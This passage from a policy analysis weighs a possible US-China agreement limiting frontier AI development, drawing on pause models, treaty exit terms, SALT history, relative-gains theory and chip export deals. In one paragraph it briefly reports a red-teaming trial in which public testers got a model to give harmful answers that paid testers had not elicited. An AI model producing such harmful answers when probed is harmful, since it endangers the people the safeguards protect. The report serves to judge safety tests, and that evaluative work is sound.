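If the follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's example, this cuts the chance of a catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises C to 2.6. The change is worthwhile as long as checking the research adds less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

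The last two rows of the table matter for American strategy. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close the six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This supports McGuire's view that a wide lead makes an agreement easier to enforce. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's advances would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing its own research by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. But a wider lead would probably also give the leader more control if the race resumed, so the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to break out. Gan doesn't model the two effects together, so the model can't show which is larger.

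Gan's simulations also suggest that an agreement is most useful at about the time it becomes hard to keep. They use a much more dangerous scenario than the payoffs do, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the chance to 29 percent, and it is only slightly lower, at 27 percent, if both pause. A 24-month pause by both cuts it to 7 percent, but in the main example support runs out before then. These figures assume that the first country to build AI better than human scientists in every field can also remove the danger from the other country's AI. If it can't, even the 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent chance.

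### How far to trust the dates

Month 18.9 is too uncertain to plan a treaty around, because Gan has no evidence for the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is only illustrative. When Gan replaces the game's milder risks with the simulation's, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even after it catches the follower cheating, because a race would probably kill everyone. So its threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made a race less deadly. In that version, the agreement has support only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In another version, with a 28 percent risk from racing, support ends almost immediately because there is less to gain from cooperating.

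The claim that the response window shrinks is more robust. It follows from the growth of compute, and it holds in every variation Gan tries that has a window. It also suggests a remedy Gan doesn't model, which is to stop both countries from adding chips. The follower's catch-up time would then stay the same throughout the pause, unless secret work on algorithms shortened it. But this would cap each country's total stock of chips, with the economic costs described earlier.

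Several simplifications make the agreement look easier to keep than it would be. In the model, every finding is true and public, so the governments never argue about evidence or respond to a false alarm. Restarting fully restores the injured country's position in the race, even if the cheater has already made progress. The model includes the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Including those secrets would lower the upper bound.

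The result also shows only that cooperation is possible. Racing remains an equilibrium: if each government expects the other to cheat, each does best by cheating, however good the monitoring is. The two would need some other reason to expect compliance, such as the costly signals Kydd describes.

Gan's assumption that being overtaken is a decisive defeat works in the opposite direction, and it doesn't follow from the model. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower overtakes it. But the leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be. If finishing first is all that matters, the follower gains little by cheating. A temporary lead is decisive only if the follower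 can use it, for instance to attack the leader's computer networks or sabotage its data centers.

Beijing would also want to know how much time it would have to respond to an American breakout. Gan assumes this window stays at 12 months throughout the pause. If it also shrinks as American compute grows, it becomes the shorter of the two windows, and support ends at month 12.4.

### Expiry dates and reviews

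Enforcement may get harder with time, so negotiators have to decide how long the limits should last and how either side can leave. Finke surveyed the exit terms of major arms control and environmental treaties and found that no treaty specifies when its purpose has been achieved. The exit terms mostly cover what happens if a member wants to leave before then.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice needed to leave |
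|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until the end of 1936 at least | Two years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first, now unlimited | Three months |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | Three months |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after a first three years in which nobody can give notice |

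A fixed expiry date is simple, because nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. It also gives the leader some protection against undetected cheating if the pause is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. If Gan's pause lasted 11 months, the leader would restart before a secret program could overtake it. But the leader would lose this protection if it renewed the pause without knowing that the follower had already started cheating. A thorough round of inspections should therefore come before each renewal.

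The drawback of a known expiry date is that everyone can prepare for it. Finke expects that if AI developers are confident an agreement won't be renewed, they will use its last months to get ready for a burst of development. The Washington naval treaty limited the ships navies could build but didn't restrict design work, so Japanese designers were able to start on the battleship *Yamato* in 1934, while the treaty was still in force. Builders laid its keel in November 1937, less than a year after the limits lapsed, and the finished ship was nearly twice the weight the treaty had allowed. An AI agreement that left preparation unrestricted would let a government assemble chips, training data and a research team, then start a huge training run on the first legal day.

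Even if neither side prepares in bad faith, the chips that accumulate during a pause make its end more dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that this unused compute could cause extremely fast progress once an agreement collapses. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that how much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been anyway. If a race would almost certainly have ended in extinction, a faster one can't be much worse. But if the risk was about 10 percent, partly because a shortage of compute would have kept progress gradual, the stockpile could raise it greatly. Raising a limit in small steps, as Finke prefers, is safer in this respect than letting it expire all at once.

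Reviews let the parties adjust the terms before the agreement fails. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no expiry date, but members would meet every three years to review it. Between meetings, technical staff could change definitions and thresholds unless the executive council vetoed the change. In Gan's main example, the first three-year review would come 17 months after support had run out. An agreement between the United States and China would probably need a review within the first year, with the power to buy better monitoring or slow the growth of compute.

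The United States and China would probably disagree about how long the term should be. As chips accumulate, Washington has less time to respond to a breakout, so it has reason to prefer a short term. Beijing might worry more that the next American president would withdraw. The Paris Agreement shows how a lock-in period can reduce that risk. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the waiting and notice periods delayed its exit until November 4, 2020, the day after the election he lost. His successor rejoined within months. The protection was temporary, since the United States gave notice again after Trump returned to office in 2025.

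### Conditions for relaxing the limits

Ideally, the limits would loosen when AI became safer to develop, whatever the date. Finke judges possible conditions for loosening them by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met. The other two criteria are how much sovereignty the parties keep and whether similar terms have worked in earlier treaties. The table gives Finke's ratings for five of the options.

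| When the limits loosen | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| When safety research and other preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| When AI has caused no serious incidents for some time | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| When a joint international project develops frontier AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
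| On conditions the parties settle later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for relaxing the limits, but it is hard to define. The parties could ask a council of experts whether development had become safe enough, but governments might weigh unemployment, misuse and loss of control differently from the council. They could also set a technical test, such as whether skilled testers can make a model produce harmful answers. Finke describes a trial in which testers worked for 3,000 hours in total and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened a challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that used the first result as its condition would have relaxed the limits too early.

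A record without incidents is easier to check, but it shows only that existing models are safe, and the agreement would cover stronger ones. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident deliberately. Requiring a joint project has a similar weakness, because any country whose participation is essential could keep the limits in place by refusing to join.

Finke would therefore let the parties settle the conditions later. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments committed to research on the ozone layer, before agreeing on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves much faster, Finke would impose the limits immediately and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them. A new organization would have five years to propose conditions dealing with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties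 still couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and this order suits governments that do. Washington and Beijing probably don't yet, so verifiability should rank higher for them. If a condition is accurate but vague, the side that wants to resume will declare that it has been met, and the other will see the resumption as a breach. Leaving the conditions to be agreed later also gives each side a veto over them, so a government that expected to win a race could block every proposal and wait for the agreement to end.

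### Leaving early

Withdrawal clauses can make governments more willing to sign a treaty, even though they seem to weaken it. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes two reasons. The clause lets a state leave if circumstances change, including if other members leave, and a long notice period makes it harder for those members to leave suddenly to gain an advantage.

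Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which is shorter than in most treaties, at about the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke reasons that a country outside the agreement, once it had enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit, could build a data center in as little as four months. A four-month notice period would let members withdraw in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

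Other proposals give more warning. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) requires six months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that justify leaving. Scher and colleagues require 12 months, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its larger clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. They know of no earlier treaty that demands so much, and a great power that had decided to race would be very unlikely to comply. The provision would still be useful, because a refusal would show the other members what the country intended.

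Short notice is riskier when the rival itself is the likely defector. Suppose China has quietly prepared to resume and could start on the day its obligations end, while American labs need seven months to reassemble their teams and free up their data centers. Four months' notice would give China a three-month head start, while 12 months' notice would give it none. A short notice period favors whichever side has prepared, so Beijing would have the same worry about an American government that planned to leave after an election.

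A loosely drafted withdrawal clause can let a state try to leave a treaty with almost no warning, as North Korea did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave the required three months' notice in March 1993, then suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it lifted the suspension and claimed that only one day of notice remained. Many governments still don't accept that it left legally, but it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty could prevent this by stating that suspending a notice cancels it and that any new notice must run for the full period.

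Vague grounds for withdrawal also help a government that has already decided to leave. The ABM and Non-Proliferation treaties let members withdraw if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests, and each member judges for itself whether this has happened. Even without such a clause, Finke notes, the general law of treaties allows withdrawal after some fundamental changes of circumstances.

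A better design would vary the notice period with the reason for withdrawal. Ordinary withdrawal could require 12 months' notice, with the limits and inspections continuing until the last day. If an outside country approached the AI frontier, four months might be enough. If inspectors confirmed a serious violation, the injured side could suspend its own obligations immediately. Each government would also need to keep enough staff and chips ready to restart within the shortest notice period, or the other could still gain a head start by leaving legally.

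## Whether the terms bind both sides equally

An agreement can be lopsided in three ways. It may set different limits for the two sides, it may set the same limit for both that burdens one far more, or its terms may be fair but only one government obeys them. Negotiators can address the first two by redrafting the terms, but unequal compliance calls for inspection and enforcement.

### The unequal ceilings of SALT I

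The best-known dispute over unequal limits followed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I. In May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a five-year Interim Agreement that froze each side's launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. The first three rows of the table come from the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Interim Agreement* (2021). The fourth comes from *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), attributed to the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser.

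| | United States | Soviet Union | Limited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 | Yes |
| Launchers on submarines | 710 | 950 | Yes |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 | Yes |
| Heavy bombers | About 450 | About 190 | No |

Neither side could reach all its ceilings at once, because above a certain level it had to dismantle an older launcher for each new one it put on a submarine. The United States could have about 1,710 launchers in total, and the Soviet Union about 2,350.

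Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favored a strong defense, immediately objected that the agreement froze the United States at a four-to-one disadvantage in the payload its missiles could carry and let the Soviets overtake it in submarines. Kissinger replied in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that Jackson should compare the agreement with having no agreement. The United States had no plans to build more launchers in the next five years, so the ceilings did not change its plans. The Soviets were building eight or nine submarines a year and, by the briefing notes' estimate, could have had more than 80 modern ones by 1977. On this view, the United States had given up less, even though its ceilings were lower. But this argument depended on a guess about Soviet plans, and the notes concede that Moscow may not have intended to build more land-based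 missiles anyway.

Counting launchers misled people in both capitals because it left out bombers and warheads, which mattered more. American engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, a technology called MIRV. It was about to raise the number of warheads on America's Minuteman missiles from roughly 1,100 to 2,100 without adding any launchers. The Soviet lead in launchers was therefore worth less than either Jackson or a Soviet general might have thought.

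Americans who took comfort in the warhead count made a different mistake, which was to assume their lead would last. The Defense Department's *SALT II*, an official history, explains that the United States accepted higher Soviet ceilings because it was ahead in warheads and accuracy, but the agreement didn't stop the Soviets from catching up in both. Soviet missiles were much bigger, so each could eventually carry more warheads. American officials began to fear a surprise attack that would destroy most of the Minuteman force in its silos.

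Moscow had its own complaints. It wanted to count American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, but not its own medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. It also claimed the right to more submarines if America's NATO allies built more, a claim Washington rejected. China could similarly ask that data centers in Britain or Japan count toward an American limit on AI.

In the summer of 1972, Jackson proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" the Soviet ones. The Senate passed it 56 to 35 on September 14, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress* (1972). Few senators wanted to vote for inferiority, and the amendment didn't define what had to be equal. Jackson's own explanations changed over the following weeks, as Michael Krepon shows in Arms Control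 Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009). In early August, Jackson wanted the two countries to have equal numbers of land-based and submarine missiles. A week later he wanted the number of launchers adjusted for throw weight, the payload a missile can deliver. By September he was including bombers. Krepon thinks Jackson was setting himself up to judge whatever treaty came next.

Jackson had a serious reason for insisting on numbers. "You cannot freeze technology," he said, as quoted in an article in the Congressional Record (1972). A lead in technology could disappear within a few years, while a lower ceiling would remain in the agreement. He was right about the technology, as the Soviets went on to develop MIRVs.

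The officials who had to carry out his request couldn't agree on a measure either. In August 1974, Kissinger suggested letting the Soviets have more launchers in return for an American advantage in missiles with MIRVs. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger answered that MIRVs were "a lot of crap" unless the missiles also had accuracy and throw weight. That November, the two superpowers settled on equal totals. The Aerospace Corporation gives these as 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Jackson still opposed the resulting treaty, SALT II, when President Carter signed it in 1979.

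### The same limit can have different effects

A common ceiling can affect the two sides unequally, depending on where it is set. When preparations for SALT II began, the United States had about 2,200 missile launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union about 2,500. With a common ceiling of 2,200, only the Soviets would have had to make cuts. A ceiling of 2,500 would have let the United States build 300 more, but Kissinger wasn't sure Congress would pay for them. In January 1974, Senator Jackson proposed reducing both sides to 1,760 launchers. In a memo sent with the draft of Nixon's reply, the *Letter From President Nixon to Senator Henry Jackson* (1974), Kissinger warned that this would make Moscow give up more than twice as many as Washington.

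A limit on compute raises the same problem. Suppose the leader in AI has 1,000 units of compute for training models and the follower has 100, a somewhat wider gap than the actual one between the United States and China. They consider three deals: a common cap of 200 units, a freeze at present levels, and a 50% cut for each. The last three columns show the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's, first with nothing else changing and then under two other assumptions.

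| Deal | Leader's limit | Follower's limit | Leader's advantage | If its algorithms improve faster | If the follower is short of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cap | 200 | 200 | None | 2.25 times | 4 times |
| Freeze | 1,000 | 100 | 10 times | 22.5 times | 20 times |
| Both cut by half | 500 | 50 | 10 times | 22.5 times | 10 times |

At first sight, the common cap favors the follower, which can double its training compute while the leader must cut its own by 80 percent. The freeze and the proportional cut preserve the leader's tenfold advantage.

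The fifth column assumes that the leader's algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the follower's twice as efficient. After two years, the leader gets nine times as much out of each unit as it did at the start, and the follower four times, so the leader's advantage grows by a factor of 9/4, or 2.25. The leader's algorithms are more likely to improve faster if the cap covers only training, because the leader can use its other 800 units to run experiments and serve customers. But if the follower can copy those algorithms, through publications or espionage, the common cap produces real parity.

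The last column assumes that chips last five years and that the follower can make only 10 units of them a year and can't import any. In the long run it can keep only 10 × 5 = 50 units running, even though the agreement allows it 200. The right to the rest is worth as little as an American right to build missiles that Congress wouldn't fund. Beijing would therefore judge a common cap partly by whether the export controls stayed in place.

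The parties should compare each deal with what would happen without it, rather than with the present, as these comparisons do. Suppose that without a freeze the leader's compute would double every year and the follower's would triple. After two years they would have 4,000 and 900 units, and the leader's advantage would have shrunk to 4.4 times. The freeze would then help the leader by keeping its advantage at ten times. If instead the leader's compute would triple every year while the follower's grew by half, they would have 9,000 and 225 units after two years. The leader's advantage would be 40 times, so the freeze would help the follower. Two governments that are optimistic about their own chip industries can therefore both see the same freeze as a sacrifice. McGuire's supporters in Washington would think it gave up a lead that tighter controls could extend, and Chinese officials who expect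 to become self-sufficient in chips would think it kept them behind.

A fair ratio also doesn't guarantee safety. If training an AI that nobody can control takes 300 units, only the common cap prevents it, because halving both sides' totals leaves the leader with 500. The safest deal in this example also takes the most from the leader, so Washington's views on fairness and on danger would conflict.

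### Would the law bind only one side?

Dodge and Hochberg claim that the Communist Party can ignore rules that American courts would enforce, an objection that applies even if the terms are equal. They expect companies in the United States to obey a treaty "more or less", and party members to make sure that Chinese companies don't.

They also say that during the Cold War, American institutions ruled out cheating while the Soviets cheated, and that cheating let an unscrupulous government learn more about the restricted weapons. This would be a real danger in AI, because a laboratory that secretly kept training larger models would learn how they behave, while one that complied would have to guess.

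Their argument is strongest for a treaty that Congress has written into domestic law. An American company that broke it could face prosecution, and any disgruntled employee could report the violation. The argument is weaker for the arrangements that exist so far, because no American court would enforce a joint statement by two presidents. Even some ratified treaties don't bind American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, as the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

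The Chinese system can also make compliance easier when Beijing wants it. In November 2020, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which was expected to be the largest in history, two days before trading was to start. An American administration would have trouble stopping a company that quickly. So the party's power over the law is mainly a problem if the leadership cheats or ignores cheating by a favored laboratory.

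Chinese commentators have raised the opposite worry, that Washington wants rules for Chinese companies that it doesn't apply to its own. Around the start of September 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post setting two conditions for talks on AI. One was to distinguish security threats from ordinary competition, as described earlier. The other, which the Center for American Progress quotes in translation, was that the United States show its rules to be "equally effective against its own companies". The post suggested that before asking China to restrict models and disclose risks, Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic, publish how they identify dangers, and have third parties audit them. Many observers took the post as a signal of Beijing's terms, though it wasn't an official statement.

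The Center thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition already. The government used export controls against two Anthropic models in 2026 and got OpenAI to agree to a limited release of GPT-5.6. It exempted Chinese open-weight models from its testing framework, so they faced fewer restrictions in the United States than American models did. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

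Beijing could reasonably find these measures less convincing. The administration kept the testing framework secret, so Chinese officials can't tell what it requires. The action against Anthropic's models restricted their use but set no limit on training. The audits, which answer the Chinese demand most directly, are more than a year away and come from one state. The measures show that Washington is willing to constrain its own companies, but not that it would hold them to a limit agreed with China.

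American openness should give Beijing more reassurance than Washington gets from China. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins themselves, so Chinese officials could read about them. Washington is much less likely to hear about a similar accident in a Chinese military laboratory. The difference is smaller for secret American government programs, but the government would have to hide those from Congress and the press as well as from China. If openness makes it harder for the United States to cheat, it also makes American promises more believable, which helps in negotiations.

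If each side could make ten inspection visits a year, China would end up knowing more than the United States, because it would start with much more public information. To give both governments the same confidence, the agreement might have to allow more visits in China. Beijing would correctly see that as an unequal obligation, even though its purpose was to make compliance more equal.

### Relative gains

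A government may reject a deal that makes it better off because the deal helps its rival more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco made this the center of *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). With no world government to protect them, he argued, states fear that today's partner will use its larger gains against them tomorrow. He wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much it minds a gap between the two. Grieco expected k to be higher between enemies than between allies, and higher when the gains could become military power.

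To apply this to AI, suppose an agreement makes each country safer by an amount worth 30 compared with having no deal. A common cap also transfers an advantage worth 20 from the leader to the follower. A freeze instead transfers 10 from the follower to the leader, because the follower had been catching up. A country refuses a deal when its U falls below zero.

| Deal | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Who might refuse |
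|---|---|---|---|
| Common cap | 10 | 50 | The leader, if its k is above 0.25 |
| Freeze | 40 | 20 | The follower, if its k is above 1 |
| Common cap, if the added safety is worth 100 | 80 | 120 | The leader, if its k is above 2 |

In the first row, the leader's utility is 10 − 40k, which is negative when k exceeds 0.25. Both countries gain from every deal in the table, but a fairly suspicious leader would reject the first deal and a very suspicious follower would reject the second. In the last row, the gap is still 40, but the added safety is worth so much that the leader would accept the deal unless it was extremely worried about its rival.

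Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) similarly concluded that relative gains matter less when the benefits of cooperation are large. Snidal also showed that they matter less when there are many states. Suppose the United States gains 3 from a deal, China gains 4 and eight other powers gain nothing. The United States falls 1 behind China but moves 3 ahead of each of the others. If only two countries matter, the United States has no gains over others to offset its loss to China. Frontier AI is close to that case, so Snidal's point about many states is less reassuring here than it would be in a trade negotiation.

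Robert Powell gave a different answer in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991). In his model, states care only about their own gains, but one that gets ahead may later be able to use force against the other. States can't sustain a deal with unequal gains if the losses from fighting are low enough to make force a real option, but they can if those losses are too high. Whether unequal gains matter therefore depends on what the rival could do with its advantage.

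Powell's test is more useful to an adviser than a general warning about rivals. China might learn more than the United States from an incident channel, but it couldn't easily turn that knowledge into an attack. If a limit let China overtake American labs in offensive hacking, it could use that lead more easily, because governments already hack each other in peacetime. Nuclear weapons make invading either country extremely dangerous, so both should be able to accept some inequality. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that superintelligence could let one power dominate the others, even a small lead at the wrong moment could be decisive.

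Washington's strongest complaint against the common cap is that the United States would give up an advantage it already has, while China would give up only the right to grow beyond a level it hasn't reached. If the agreement then failed, the United States might not get its lead back. Money or concessions on other matters could compensate it for some of this loss, but not if it thinks its security is at stake.

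Beijing's strongest complaint is against the freeze, which would write China's present lag into the agreement even though American export controls caused part of it. A Chinese negotiator could point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did something similar by letting five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbidding them to all other members. China is one of the five, so its diplomats know the advantage of being among the countries such a rule favors.

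Both complaints depend partly on how long the limits last. China could resume catching up after a one-year freeze. After a one-year common cap, the United States could use its 800 surplus units for training again, unless the deal had required it to destroy them.

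## What is paid for the agreement

An agreement can pass all the earlier tests and still be a bad deal if one government conceded too much to get it. A concession here is anything one side gives the other for its signature, in addition to the limits both accept. It could be advanced chips, lower tariffs or the prestige of a summit.

How much a government gives up in a concession depends on what it would have done otherwise. In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted Chinese firms, under the Affiliates Rule. In October, China expanded its controls on rare earths. The two presidents then met in South Korea, and each side suspended its new measure, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* recounts. The American rule was six weeks old. Governments can create restrictions to trade them away,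 so an adviser shouldn't count the removal of a new one as a great sacrifice by either side.

### Pricing a concession

An adviser should ask whether the government can take the concession back, whether it strengthens the rival in the field the agreement limits, whether the rival receives it before or after doing its part, and whether it invites further demands. The table applies the first two questions to six things Washington could offer.

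| Concession | Can Washington take it back? | Does it strengthen Chinese AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered chips | No | Yes, for as long as they last |
| A license for chips not yet shipped | Yes | Only once the chips arrive |
| Rented time on chips outside China | Yes, but not the models already trained on them | Yes |
| Suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Yes, but not what companies buy in the meantime | Somewhat |
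| Lower tariffs on ordinary goods | Yes | Hardly |
| Published safety research | No | Slightly, and it may make Chinese models safer |

Giving a rival chips in exchange for a limit on AI makes the limit harder to enforce. In Gan's model of a pause, equal compute cuts the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 4.4, so Washington would have less time to respond.

Tariff cuts don't have this drawback. Stanciuc reports that a US-China Board of Trade, which began work by September 2026, is meant to negotiate tariff cuts on goods that neither government considers strategic. But lower tariffs may not be enough to persuade Beijing to accept a serious limit.

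### The record of American chip sales

The United States has bargained with chips since at least 2025, but not in exchange for restraint in AI. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier controls. It reversed the ban in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. A rival won't give much in return for a concession it doesn't want very much, and after the ban was lifted, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly over suspected security flaws.

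In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales to China of a much more powerful chip, the H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ArcaMax. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms. The bureau runs the Commerce Department's export controls. Its default had been to refuse licenses for such chips, but it would now consider applications case by case. Sellers had to show that exports wouldn't delay American orders, and could send China at most half as many of each chip as they had shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test samples, and buyers had to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

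None of these conditions required China to limit its own AI. Washington was giving up some of its leverage for money, and it can't offer the same chips again in exchange for an agreement.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips and that the bureau had approved more than 879,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms, accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so 879,000 of them could complete about 30 training runs of 10^26 operations each in 100 days.

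Most of those chips may never have arrived. Reuters found no deliveries by May, and a Commerce official told Congress in July that there had been "very few". Several big Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them. A company with 10,000 would need about 290 days for one such training run. McGuire told Reuters that over 30 percent of the chips "sent to China" had gone to military-linked companies, but the figure describes approvals, not deliveries. The difference affects how much Washington has conceded, because it can still revoke an unused license.

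The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had left export controls out of the September 2026 talks. That was sensible for an incident channel, which benefits both countries and shouldn't require a concession on compute. But it also left Washington with less to offer in exchange for any harder agreement.

The weeks around the November summit show how both governments use reversible measures.

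| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| November 9 | Washington extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to January 10, 2027 |
| November 9 | Beijing extends its suspension of the newer rare-earth controls, and of restrictions on 16 American entities, for two months |
| November 16 | Washington announces tighter controls on Chinese companies' access to chips abroad |
| November 19 | The tighter controls take effect, on the day scheduled for the Trump–Xi meeting |
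| November 24 | Beijing extends its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, to January 27, 2027 |

The tighter controls, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), cover foreign data centers that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies. They also require licenses to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) attributes the timing partly to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling, and notes that Trump often takes such steps before meeting Xi. The rule can't have surprised diplomats, because according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and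 the National Security Council wrote it, and the Treasury's head, Scott Bessent, was also leading the AI talks.

Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion". A week later, Beijing extended its suspension of the metals ban anyway. A Chinese trade researcher presented this as "goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The extension also preserved the threat of a ban. Tighter chip controls didn't immediately end the trade truce, but this sequence doesn't show that they gained Washington anything.

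### For a promise, in stages, or not at all

Suppose that Washington wants a limit on frontier training and uses the same scale as before: 80 if both sides keep the deal, 50 with no deal and 20 if China cheats. Beijing asks for a quantity of chips that would cost the United States 12 points by strengthening Chinese AI. Washington has three options:

- It can deliver all the chips in return for a promise. If p is the chance that China complies, signing is worth p(80 − 12) + (1 − p)(20 − 12) = 60p + 8.
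- It can deliver them in four batches, each after inspectors confirm that China has taken an agreed step. If a cheating China gets only the first batch, which costs 3 points, signing is worth p(80 − 12) + (1 − p)(20 − 3) = 51p + 17.
- It can refuse to link chips to the deal, so that signing is worth 60p + 20.

The chance of compliance probably differs among the three. China would have more to lose by breaking the agreement while it was waiting for the next batch of chips, and nothing more to gain from complying once it had them all. The third column of the table contains illustrative guesses.

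| Option | Break-even probability | Assumed chance of compliance | Value of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for a promise | 70% | 55% | 41 |
| Chips in stages | 65% | 75% | 55 |
| No link | 50% | 45% | 47 |

With these numbers, only the staged sale gives Washington more than the 50 points it gets without a deal. Staging lowers the break-even probability only slightly, and most of its advantage comes from making China more likely to comply. If China were at least 59 percent likely to comply without being sold any chips, Washington would do better to refuse to link chip sales to the agreement.

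A staged sale has a weak point at the end, because Washington has nothing left to withhold after the last batch. The quarterly batches suggested earlier would avoid this, but they would also keep adding to China's compute. Beijing would take a risk too, because it would have to admit inspectors before receiving most of the chips and couldn't take back what they learned if Washington stopped delivering. Small steps protect both sides, so the first batch should be small and the first inspections should reveal similarly little.

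Renting out computing time would be easier to reverse than selling chips. Washington could license a data center in a third country to serve Chinese companies and cut off their access after a violation. China would keep any models it had already trained there, so the data center would need to monitor what customers did. The November rule restricts this kind of access through licenses, so Washington could still offer some of it as part of a deal.

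Many in Congress reject any link. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". They reason that a chip useful to the Chinese military is just as useful after Beijing signs a promise about something else. That is a good argument against the first option, but a weaker one against a small staged sale if the agreement would reduce a greater danger than the chips would add.

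### Appeasement and a reputation for backing down

Opponents of concessions often compare them to the Munich agreement of September 1938. Britain and France let Germany annex the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, after Hitler said it was his last territorial claim in Europe. He took most of the remaining Czech lands six months later. The appeasement argument is that concessions both teach an aggressor that threats work and strengthen it for its next demand. Munich certainly strengthened Germany, because Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications and Germany went on to capture its arms factories and tanks.

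Selling chips could do both kinds of harm. If Beijing can get American chips by restricting rare earths, it has a reason to restrict them again, and it would have better AI the next time. Pressure for larger sales also comes from American chip companies, which requested almost four times as many exports as the government approved.

Political scientists disagree about whether backing down makes a government's later threats less credible. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied what leaders said in private during the crises that preceded the Second World War, the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He found that they judged an opponent's threats mostly by its current power and interests rather than its past behavior. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet American and British officials kept taking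 his threats seriously because Soviet nuclear forces were growing.

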